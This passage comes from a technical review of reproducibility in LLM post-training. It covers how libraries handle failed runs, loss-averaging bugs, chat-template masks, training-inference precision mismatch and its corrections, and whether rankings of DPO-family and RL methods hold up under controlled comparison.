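| 3 | hides failures in a way that changes the main published number | 11 |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository, OpenAI's simple-evals, has two parts with different ratings. None of the 50 repositories reports the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to its main score.

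Fifteen of the repositories are reinforcement learning frameworks, and the best score among them was a 2. Twelve got that score, including TRL, verl, OpenRLHF and rllm, a framework from Berkeley. Verifiers, ms-swift and Trinity-RFT got a 3, which is worse. If an episode has no valid trajectory, rllm drops it, and doesn't pass on the number of dropped episodes with the training data. In Trinity-RFT, a timeout produces a record marked as failed, but the code that collects the results never checks the mark.

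The fifteen ratings are not fully independent, because MATPO and RL-Factory both contain verl's code, as their file paths show. RL-Factory also shares verl's rule of scoring some timeouts as zero.

Masters and colleagues also list 37 cases in which two reporting rules give different values for success, cost or time. Only five apply both rules to the same output. Thirteen compare the same model and task across separate runs or reports, twelve involve one name with two definitions, and seven are differences within a single tool. The list is good evidence that published numbers depend on reporting rules, but weaker evidence of how much of the variation comes from having many libraries.

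The audit has other limits. The team chose the repositories by category instead of at random, and they were arguing for their own format for publishing rollouts. More importantly, reading code shows what happens after a failure but not how often failures occur. If one check in 10,000 times out, the rule for handling it hardly matters. It matters much more for agents that depend on web pages, code sandboxes and long tool calls.

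### Gradient accumulation in supervised fine-tuning

SFT has a much simpler loss than GRPO, but several libraries computed it incorrectly for years. The error, which became public in 2024, was in gradient accumulation. When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches, processes them one at a time, and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. The total should equal the gradient computed on the whole batch at once.

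Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The correct average over all 100 tokens is

$$\frac{10 \times 2.0 + 90 \times 1.0}{100} = 1.1$$

The faulty code averaged the two means and got 1.5, which gave each token in the small micro-batch nine times the weight of a token in the large one. The correct method adds up all the token losses and divides once by the total number of tokens.

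This error made the training result depend on a setting that should affect only memory use. Two researchers with the same data, model and batch size could train different models because one had a smaller GPU and needed more micro-batches. Jiang and colleagues write that the mistake silently harmed the training of countless models, but they give no measurements. The two methods give the same result if every micro-batch has the same number of tokens, and they differ more as the token counts become more uneven.

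Averaging across several GPUs can cause the same problem, and TRL now counts tokens across all of them by default. The problem also affects reinforcement learning. TRL's `bnpo` loss averages over the tokens in each local batch, and Hugging Face warns that results can vary with the local batch size. With one response per local batch, the loss becomes the original per-response average. In the earlier example, reducing the local batch size to one response to save memory would raise the 100-token response's share of the loss from 9% to 50%.

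The current loss code in verl avoids this by dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch, and it stops with an error if that number is missing when using several GPUs. An older, deprecated loss function in the same file calls the averaging code without this total, so it averages over the local tokens only. Two runs that both used `token-mean` may therefore have computed different losses if they used different versions of verl.

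### Chat templates and tokenisation

Two libraries can train on different text even when they use the same loss function. They can differ in the chat template, the system message they add, or which tokens count towards the loss. A chat template is a short program that turns a list of messages into one string, with markers to show where each turn begins and ends.

A small change in format can make a model score much worse if the new format doesn't suit it. Masters and colleagues cite a study in which changing only the prompt template moved the scores of Mistral and Mixtral models by up to 24.6 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They also cite two MMLU scores for the same LLaMA-65B weights, 63.7 with the original Berkeley code and 48.8 with lm-eval. The two programs used different prompts and extracted the answers differently. Both examples concern evaluation, so they don't show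 how much a template changes what a model learns.

In reinforcement learning, the format can also change between generation and training within a single run. A verl user reported this in 2025 while training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on multi-turn conversations. After the inference engine had generated the model's replies, the training side applied the chat template to the finished conversation. The template added an empty thinking section to some of the model's turns, so those turns contained tokens the model had not generated.

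The extra tokens shifted everything after them. Training code uses a mask, a list of ones and zeros, to show which tokens the model wrote and should learn from. In conversations of about 40,000 tokens, the mask was off by tens of tokens. Near the edges of a turn, the model could learn from text that a user or a tool had written and miss some of its own. The run didn't crash, and the mask was still correct for most tokens, so the reward curve alone might not have revealed the fault.

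Six users reproduced the problem, and reports in the Qwen projects confirmed that it came from the model's template. A library can avoid it by keeping the exact tokens that the inference engine produced instead of rebuilding them from text. verl has a check that compares the original tokens with the rebuilt ones and warns if they differ. A run that passes this check can still have a training-inference mismatch, because the two engines can assign different probabilities to the same tokens.

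## Can the engines underneath change the result when the code is the same?

The engines can change the result in reinforcement learning. The inference engine and the training engine load the same weights but assign different probabilities to the same tokens, so a method meant to train on samples from the current policy trains on samples from a slightly different one. Yao, Liu and colleagues described this training-inference mismatch in August 2025, using Qwen2.5-32B on 32 H100 GPUs. Most differences were small, but for certain tokens the inference engine, vLLM, gave a probability of 1 and the training engine, FSDP, gave 0.

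SFT and DPO avoid the problem because neither needs an inference engine during training. A bad pairing of training and inference engines can therefore lower GRPO's score in a comparison with DPO without changing DPO's.

### Where the difference comes from

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down. An inference engine generates one token at a time for a changing batch of responses, while a training engine processes all the tokens of a finished response together. The two engines add in different orders even if they use the same kernels (the small GPU programs that carry out each operation), and usually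 the kernels differ too.

Precision determines how large the rounding errors are. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, the older 16-bit format, the next number is about 1.001. However, FP16 covers a much narrower range and can't store numbers above about 65,500.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows the errors in one sentence from Qwen3-8B. vLLM wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", and the training engine gave most of those tokens nearly the same probabilities as vLLM did. But after "states", where vLLM had written "that", the training engine's most likely token was a colon followed by a line break.

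Mixture-of-experts models have larger errors because a tiny difference can send a token to another expert, and that change spreads through all later layers. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the differences stayed close to zero in an ordinary model, but a mixture-of-experts model had many more extreme ones.

When generation and training overlap, the inference engine also uses older weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources exactly. If $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the inference engine's probability for a token and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the training engine's probability under the same old weights, then

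$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

The numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant in their runs. The lag grew with each update until the inference engine received new weights.

### The importance ratio

The standard correction weights each token by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities:

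$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the training engine gives a token a probability of 30% and the inference engine gives it 20%. The token turns up in the rollouts only two-thirds as often as it should, and a weight of 1.5 compensates. But if the probabilities are 1% and 0.001%, the weight is 1,000 and one token can dominate the whole update. Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed for this problem, therefore caps the weight at a constant $C$:

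$$J_{\text{TIS}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min(k_t, C)\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

With $C = 2$, the weight of 1.5 stays the same and the weight of 1,000 becomes 2. Masking is a stricter alternative that drops tokens whose weight is above the limit.

Weighting each token separately corrects for how likely the engine was to choose that token, but not for how likely it was to write the text before it. Correcting for the whole response requires multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, so small errors compound. If each ratio is 0.999, the product is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ over 1,000 tokens and about 0.00005 over 10,000.

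Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel. If each were 0.999 or 1.001 at random, the product over 1,000 tokens would typically be within a few percent of 1. The products must also average 1 over responses sampled from the inference engine, as long as it can generate every response the training engine can. If most products are near 0.37, a few must be far above 1, and those few responses dominate the gradient. This makes whole-response corrections noisier, though less biased, than per-token corrections.

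Computing $k_t$ also takes time, because the training engine must process every response once more before the update. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that this extra pass takes about 25% of training time.

### Can the mismatch ruin a run by itself?

Training runs collapse for many reasons, so the best test of an engine's effect changes only the engine. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, an inference engine for verl whose probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. The paper then compares VeXact with vLLM, first using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and has no clipping.

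On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534.

The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. A library can get the old probabilities in the ratio $\rho_t$ by recomputing them with the training engine or by using the ones the inference engine recorded. Both choices failed with vLLM. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped almost to zero after step 1,665. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93, and runs with two other random seeds supported the same conclusion.

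Recorded probabilities correctly describe how the engine sampled, so something else must explain why using them failed. The team suggests that some updates improve the model when it runs in the training engine but not when it runs in the inference engine. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction when the updated model ran in vLLM, compared with none with VeXact. Qi and colleagues raise the same concern about the finished model, because users normally run it in an inference engine.

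These experiments are strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse, but they don't show how often it does. Marek and Ryabinin trained the base version of the same 30-billion-parameter model for 800 steps with no correction. The run was stable and reached 58% training accuracy, even though their sampler used 8-bit numbers. They had trouble finding natural settings in which the best corrections gave clearly different results within a few GPU hours, so they made the mismatch artificially severe. When they also cut the sampler's stored attention values to four bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps.

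Marek and Ryabinin report similar disagreement elsewhere. One group found 8-bit rollouts stable with a simple per-token correction, while Microsoft's AI team saw runs diverge with 16-bit sampling despite efforts to reduce the mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin think both results are possible because the damage accumulates, so a mild mismatch may cause visible harm only in a long run. If they are right, a short comparison between two methods could miss a fault that would change the result of a longer one.

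### Is BF16 to blame?

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to BF16 and recommend using FP16 for both training and generation. They tested this on 1,460 MATH problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should therefore get close to 100% on them. Each batch had 64 problems, with eight responses per problem.

In BF16, GRPO without a correction peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in OAT, then collapsed. Truncated importance sampling raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. Masking whole responses kept training stable and reached 95%, though learning was slow. FP16 runs reached 99%. On AIME 2024, FP16 scored 39% and BF16 with the best correction scored 34%.

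The engines agreed more closely in FP16, where the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller than in BF16. The benefit of FP16 doesn't seem to come from better answers during generation, because before any training the model scored 20.1% on AIME 2024 in FP16 and 22.6% in BF16, with an 8,000-token limit.

With FP16, the methods became almost indistinguishable. A researcher using BF16 could have concluded that one method was much more effective for learning than another, when its advantage was mainly a higher tolerance for rounding errors.

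The team found the same advantage in LoRA training, a 14-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model. Unsloth's *FP16 vs BF16 for RL* reports that FP16 was also more stable in the developers' own check. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that FP16's narrow range could cause problems in extremely large models.

Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which the main danger is using different precisions in the two engines. The developers trained Qwen3-0.6B to write the shortest response possible, which any working method should learn in a few steps:

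| Stored weights | Training calculations | vLLM | Learning rate | Learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | no |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | yes |
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | no |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | yes |

In the first row, more precise training made the result worse. TRL's asynchronous trainer uses vLLM's recorded probabilities in $\rho_t$, so the ratio can differ from 1 before the policy has changed. If a rounding difference pushes the ratio above 1.2 for a good token, clipping removes that token's gradient, an effect Hugging Face calls phantom clipping. By step 50, the precision gap was distorting the ratio by more than 10% for about a quarter of the tokens. On average, each update improved the model running in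 vLLM about 5.5 times as much when the precisions matched.

Hugging Face says that training fails exactly when the precisions differ and the learning rate is too low. The fifth row contradicts this, because training fails there even though everything is in BF16. A more likely cause is that BF16 weights can't store small updates, so adding 0.000001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. The test was also very simple, so phantom clipping may matter less in long reasoning runs, where other errors have time to build up.

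*Beyond Precision (2026)* argues that the mismatch is part of an optimisation failure that grows with gradient noise as the model changes, rather than a fixed numerical fault. It proposes lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer, and reports better peak results than importance sampling. This explanation is compatible with the VeXact experiments, since numerical errors could start a failure that a high learning rate makes worse.

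### Which correction works best?

Marek and Ryabinin blame a part of the gradient that they call drift. Suppose every response gets a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, so the average update should be zero. When the engines don't match, the average update isn't zero, and it pulls the training engine's policy towards the inference engine's. The inference engine then receives the new weights and adds its error again, so the policy that training is pulled towards keeps moving.

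The score centering correction subtracts the average gradient that the inference engine's token probabilities would produce. In the most severe test on the 30-billion-parameter model, it reached 30% training accuracy, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

Li and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the source of the mismatch. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle, and tested it on 64 new puzzles. One sampler used 8-bit numbers, and the other kept its initial weights throughout training, a far greater delay than most teams would allow.

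| Correction | Accuracy, 8-bit sampler | Accuracy, outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training with neither problem reached 46.5%. With only 64 puzzles, the small gaps in the middle column mean little. The reversal in the last column is large enough to matter, and a team that chose score centering based on 8-bit tests could do badly after moving to an asynchronous library.

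Researchers disagree even about how to apply a cap. Yu, Zhao and colleagues point out that the same difference in odds between engines produces a larger ratio for uncertain tokens. If the engines' odds for a token differ by a factor of three, the ratio is 2 when the training engine's probability is 50% but only 1.02 when it is 99%. A fixed cap therefore mainly affects uncertain tokens. The team instead proposes a cap of $1 + \lambda(1 - p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the training engine's probability and $\lambda$ is a constant. This cap produced the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

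It also shows that a small detail in the code can greatly affect how well a correction works. For very confident tokens, the cap is so close to 1 that rounding in the stored probabilities affects it. Without a small lower limit on $1 - p_t$, the average score fell from 34.78 to 29.02, which is a bigger change than the gains many papers report.

### Deterministic inference

Developers can also try to remove the numerical difference. This requires both engines to compute identical values, whatever else is in the batch. Determinism alone isn't enough, because a system can give the same output every time it runs while its two engines still compute different values. Thinking Machines Lab published kernels in 2025 whose results don't depend on the batch, and VeXact builds on them.

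In November 2025, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* described the same kind of match between vLLM and TorchTitan. The developers checked every kernel call in the forward pass, used vLLM's operations in both engines, and wrote the missing gradient code. In a 100-step demonstration on Qwen3 1.7B, the model learned in fewer steps and reached a higher reward when the engines matched. This is encouraging, but one short run on a small model can't show how large the benefit usually is.

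verl has a mode for repeating a run exactly. According to verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, it typically lowers throughput by 10–30%, and by much more if the run uses a reward model. The developers recommend it only for debugging, regression tests and research. It doesn't support agents that act over several turns, and verl lists vLLM as the only inference engine it works with. A researcher who uses SGLang can't repeat a run bit for bit this way.

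### When an engine update changes the result

A new engine version can change training even if nobody edits the training code. *vLLM V0 to V1* shows that when ServiceNow's developers moved PipelineRL from vLLM's V0 engine to V1, their first V1 run had a clearly different reward curve.

*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) explains that one cause was that V1 by default returned probabilities from before the sampling settings were applied, while PipelineRL needed the ones the sampler had used. Suppose two tokens have raw probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the temperature is 0.5, which favours likely tokens. The engine picks the first token 94% of the time but reports 80%. If the training engine correctly computes 94%, the ratio is 1.18 for the first token and 0.29 for the second, although the weights are identical.

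A setting called `processed_logprobs` fixed that problem. The developers also had to compute the model's final layer in FP32, and the reward curve then followed the old one. They had first suspected that the training objective needed a correction, but adding one too early could have hidden the faults in the engine.

The cause of a regression isn't always clear. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a vLLM forum thread, a user reports worse training after an upgrade. A change in when the engine recorded probabilities looked like a plausible cause, but the user reversed it and got the same reward curve. One report can't establish how common such regressions are, but it shows why a paper needs to give the engine's version as well as the library's.

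### How much of this comes from fragmentation?

Most of the mismatch would remain even if only one post-training library existed. That library would still use separate engines for speed, round its numbers, and train on slightly old responses if it overlapped generation with training. Changes in vLLM or SGLang would also affect it.

Fragmentation increases the number of engine pairs to check, and matching one pair does little for the others. VeXact matches FSDP, and vLLM's developers matched TorchTitan, but neither project helps someone who trains with Megatron and generates with SGLang.

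Tools also differ in how they correct the mismatch between training and inference. Within 17 days of their first post, Yao and colleagues listed slime, verl, OAT, SkyRL and OpenRLHF as having added truncated importance sampling. The versions then diverged. By October 2025, verl's developers had replaced their original settings with a new system, according to verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling*, and verl's *Rollout Correction* now also covers rejecting samples. XTuner has its own correction module. The ms-swift documentation page *training inference mismatch* describes an option that measures the mismatch without correcting it.

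Libraries also allow different amounts of policy lag. In its March 2026 survey, Hugging Face found that OAT and MILES generated at most one batch ahead, while PipelineRL's queue had no fixed limit. So two papers that both report GRPO with importance sampling can still differ in the cap, the age of the responses and what happens to extreme tokens.

The BF16 test by Qi and colleagues comes closest to measuring the difference between libraries. In that test, uncorrected GRPO peaked 11 points higher in OAT than in verl. They think the training engines explain the gap, since OAT used DeepSpeed and verl used FSDP. But they didn't swap the engines within one library, and they had already found and fixed a bug in verl's version of Dr. GRPO, so other differences in the code could explain part of the gap.

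## Do rankings of alignment methods survive a controlled comparison?

Some rankings survive, but many depend on details that papers treat as minor. Gaps of one or two points are especially unreliable because they can change with the random seed, the learning rate or the rule for extracting a model's answers, even when every method runs in the same codebase.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

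A fair comparison changes the method and keeps everything else the same.

| Held fixed | What has to match | How separate codebases break it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | the weights and their precision | one library trains in BF16 and another in FP32 |
| Data | the examples and their exact text | chat templates and masks differ |
| Tuning budget | the effort spent on finding good settings | a team tunes its own method and runs the rival on another library's defaults |
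| Evaluation | the prompts, the answer checker and the rule for choosing a checkpoint | each team uses its own evaluation code |
| Seeds | the number of repeated runs | the same seed number leads to different random choices |
| Code | everything outside the method itself | loss averaging, engines and the handling of failed rewards all change at once |

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Within one codebase, researchers can use the same seed for two methods so that the examples come in the same order, which removes some noise from the comparison. Across codebases, they can usually compare only averages over several runs.

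The tuning budget is harder to equalise, because giving every method the same settings can be unfair. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a DPO variant of the same name, warns that earlier research may have compared new methods with poorly tuned baselines. The SimPO team tried four learning rates for every preference method, since the best rate differed between methods. They also tried 12 combinations of SimPO's own two settings, but only three values of DPO's single setting. If the team ran every combination, they picked SimPO's best score from 48 runs and DPO's from 12. The best of 48 noisy scores will usually be higher than the best of 12, even if the methods are equally good.

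Lyngkhoi and colleagues argue in *AlignTune* that using TRL directly makes controlled comparisons difficult because it commits people to one backend. This does make it hard to test whether the backend changed a result, but it helps when comparing DPO with GRPO because it keeps the backend constant.

### OXRL: 51 algorithms in one framework

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) puts 51 algorithms into one framework, OXRL. The algorithms share code for model loading, data preparation, training with DeepSpeed and evaluation, so adding a method means writing only its loss function. The study's roughly 240 training runs used about 235 hours of H100 time, which Li prices at roughly $705. The results tables cover 24 of the 51 algorithms.

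All runs started from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training problems came from GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of answers that the model had written. The table shows the percentage of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems that each model solved.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
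| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | – | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 |
| SGRPO | 32.45 | 58.00 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.86 | 39.58 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.15 | 5.23 | – | – |

IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. The last three rows are versions of GRPO, of which only SGRPO works token by token.

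Li draws three conclusions, each weaker than it first appears: rankings depend on model size, changes to DPO's loss function bring almost no benefit, and the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training.

### Did SimPO go from worst to best?

Of the five methods that Li trained at both 1.5B and 7B, SimPO scored lowest at 1.5B and highest at 7B. Outside this group, CISPO scored far lower than SimPO at 1.5B. Li ran no reinforcement learning at 7B, so SimPO was not compared with reinforcement learning methods at that size.

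The 7B result also depends on how lm-eval, the evaluation package, extracts answers from responses. For GSM8K, its strict rule accepts only a number after the marker used in GSM8K's own solutions, while its flexible rule takes the last number in the response.

| Method at 7B | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
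| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |

Under the flexible rule, SimPO falls from first to fourth and DPO comes first. Li reads SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. But the strict rule can accept a response that the flexible rule rejects only if another number follows the correct answer, so SimPO's model may often have kept writing after giving its answer. SFT's decline is more robust, since it ranked first of the five at 1.5B and last at 7B under both rules, although at 7B it trails SimPO by only 0.7 points under the flexible rule.

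At 3B, whether training helped depends on the scoring rule. The starting model scored 10.69% under the strict rule and 62.93% under the flexible one. In the original runs, SFT raised the strict score to 18.04% but lowered the flexible score to 44.28%, and DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score further.

This also weakens Li's argument that model size caused the reversal. The 7B runs used LoRA, while the main runs on smaller models trained all the weights, so size and training technique changed together. To separate them, Li repeated three methods at 3B with LoRA and found little difference from full training. But the strict scores at 3B mostly measure formatting, and Li had no hardware for full training at 7B, so the comparison lacks one of the four combinations of size and technique needed for the argument.

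### SimPO's settings

SimPO drops DPO's reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta - \gamma\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

The margin $\gamma$ sets how far apart the responses should be, and training reaches it when $\Delta = \gamma/\beta$. DPO's $\beta$ multiplies a sum over all the tokens in a response, but SimPO's multiplies an average, which is much smaller, so SimPO needs a larger $\beta$. The SimPO team used a $\beta$ of 2.0 or 2.5, whereas Li used 0.1, the same value as for DPO, with a $\gamma$ of 0.5.

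A pair's weight in the update is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$. The table compares OXRL's settings with those the SimPO team chose for one of their Llama 3 models.

| Settings | Target gap $\gamma/\beta$ | Weight of a pair in the wrong order ($\Delta = -0.5$) | Weight of a well-separated pair ($\Delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OXRL: $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 5 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
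| SimPO team: $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A gap of 5 means the tokens of the preferred response are, on average, about 148 times as likely as those of the rejected one. Almost no pair will reach that, so OXRL's version keeps pushing all pairs apart with nearly equal force, including pairs the model already ranks correctly. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) analyses the same effect and concludes that SimPO's results are highly sensitive to $\beta$.

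The best value also varies between datasets. *Dr. SoW* (2024) describes a search over $\beta$ values from 10 to 18 to deal with SimPO's unstable training. But OXRL used a $\gamma/\beta$ ratio of 5, compared with 0.3 in *Dr. SoW* and between 0.12 and 0.8 in the SimPO team's final settings.

Li says the DPO variants ran with their published default settings, but the listed SimPO settings differ from SimPO's published defaults, so its poor result at 1.5B is weak evidence against the method. Still, a better $\beta$ might not have fixed that result. SimPO got its high strict score at 7B with the same $\beta$, and the SimPO team found that most preference methods, including their own, could lower GSM8K scores.

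### Do any DPO variants beat DPO?

Li trained 1.5B-parameter models with 20 methods from the DPO family, including plain DPO, using five seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.76%. Eleven of the other 19 methods had higher averages, led by ORPO with 53.89%. Among 19 tests at the usual 5% level, about one would look significant by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19 and required a p-value below 0.0026. By that standard, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO, at 38.23%, was significantly worse.

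A failure to find a difference isn't evidence that the methods are equal. Li says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap, but ORPO's lead of 4.12 points was not statistically significant. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, and a rival whose scores varied as much would need a lead of about six points to reach significance. The study could therefore have missed improvements larger than those many papers report.

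Li's other runs suggest that at least one variant, IPO, was better than DPO on this task. In the 1.5B runs with corrected seeds, IPO scored between 52.01% and 52.54% and DPO between 48.22% and 49.58%, although there were only three runs of each. These results don't fit well with Li's estimate that the choice of loss function changes the score by about one point.

### Identical seeds and broken runs

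The seeds needed correcting because many of them had no effect. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets the order of the training examples and uses seed 0 by default. OXRL didn't pass it the seed for each run, so SFT and the preference methods saw the examples in the same order every time. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. The appendix describes a setting that OXRL left at its default, though Li calls this a bug in PyTorch.

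After fixing the problem, Li retrained the five offline methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. Their order stayed the same, but SimPO's score fell from 43.44% to an average of 38.67%. At 3B, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li didn't retrain the 7B models after the fix, so the spread of 0.0 reported for SFT, DPO and SimPO at that size comes from repeating an identical run.

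The 100 runs of the DPO family have a related problem. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 variants, all five seeds ended with exactly the same loss, yet accuracy had a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for every variant. Identical models that always choose the most likely token should get identical scores. The significance tests depend on this variation, but its source is unclear.

CISPO's result almost certainly reflects a failed run rather than a fair test of the method. The trained model answered only two of 1,319 problems correctly (0.15%), down from about 258 before training. Between 73% and 85% of CISPO's probability ratios hit the clipping limits, and the KL values were "not a number". The CISPO and GSPO scores at 1.5B also come from checkpoints saved after the first of three training epochs, so they are hard to compare with SGRPO's.

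### The small spread on MATH

Li also tested 1.5B models on the 5,000 problems in MATH. The scores of the five methods compared spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH. On three general benchmarks, each trained model's average was within 0.29 points of the starting model's.

The gap of 0.54 points is 27 problems, which is smaller than the sampling error of a single score near 27%, about 0.6 points. The order of the methods on MATH is therefore noise, including SimPO's rise from last to second place, which Li observed. All of these models had trained on GSM8K, and the differences learned there didn't carry over to harder problems. The methods might still differ if someone trained them on MATH.

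### What a shared codebase controls

OXRL compared the methods using the same training engine, numerical precision, way of loading models and evaluation code, which usually differ between papers. The comparison is best controlled for the offline methods, because training-inference mismatch could still have affected the three versions of GRPO.

Methods that share a codebase can still need different settings. Li used a learning rate of 0.000001 throughout. The SimPO paper used a rate 20 times as high, 0.00002, for SFT on different data, so the tiny SFT gain at 7B could come from a rate that was too low. Computing time can also differ between methods that share code. At 1.5B, SGRPO took about 2.8 GPU-hours and SFT took 0.23.

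Shared code also spread the sampler fault to most of the offline methods, and the fault made their results look more stable than they were. If the methods had come from separate libraries, a researcher might have noticed that changing the seed changed the results in one library but not in another.

### Earlier comparisons

Before OXRL, comparisons covered fewer methods or a single model size. In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, and Ivison and colleagues separated the effects of data, training procedure and loss function. According to Li, both studies covered only two or three algorithms. They also predate the surge in GRPO training after DeepSeek-R1, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, Spangher and colleagues compared 17 algorithms over 3,500 runs, about 15 times as many runs as OXRL. But they used one model size, so they couldn't test whether the ranking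 changes as models grow.

Li compares the DPO result with a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. In that study, Lucic and colleagues found that most variants didn't beat the original under controlled conditions, although many papers had reported improvements.

Methods that choose or reweight the training problems for GRPO showed a similar pattern. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) tested eight of them with one shared recipe on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by 7.76 points, and none of the eight was clearly better or worse than that. Their averages were within about one point of each other. *DataFlex-RL* notes that this doesn't prove the methods equivalent, and that longer training or other settings might reveal a difference.

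### Five versions of PPO

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of whether libraries are interchangeable in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They ran PPO from five libraries on 56 Atari games, using the same hyperparameters and training five agents for each library and game. Agents from Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines outscored a professional human tester in half of their runs, while agents from RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%.

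Tianshou's developers traced the library's poor result to a misleading code example in its repository that Hundal and colleagues had followed. The cause of RLlib's result remained unknown and could include a configuration mistake by the researchers.

The three better libraries performed about equally well overall but differed significantly in nine games. In Atlantis, agents from Baselines averaged about 2.09 million points, compared with 0.88 million for Stable Baselines3 and 0.95 million for CleanRL. The main cause was that Baselines used Gym, which by default allowed longer episodes than Gymnasium, the newer package the other two used. When Hundal and colleagues set the same episode limit, the Baselines average in Atlantis fell to 0.85 million, and the significant difference disappeared in three of the nine games. The libraries also clipped and averaged gradients differently, but switching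 those features off didn't remove the gaps.

Some of the remaining differences may be due to chance. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three games would look different even if the libraries were identical. Under the stricter threshold that Li used for DPO variants, adapted to 56 tests, four of the nine games would still count as different before the fix, and one would after it.

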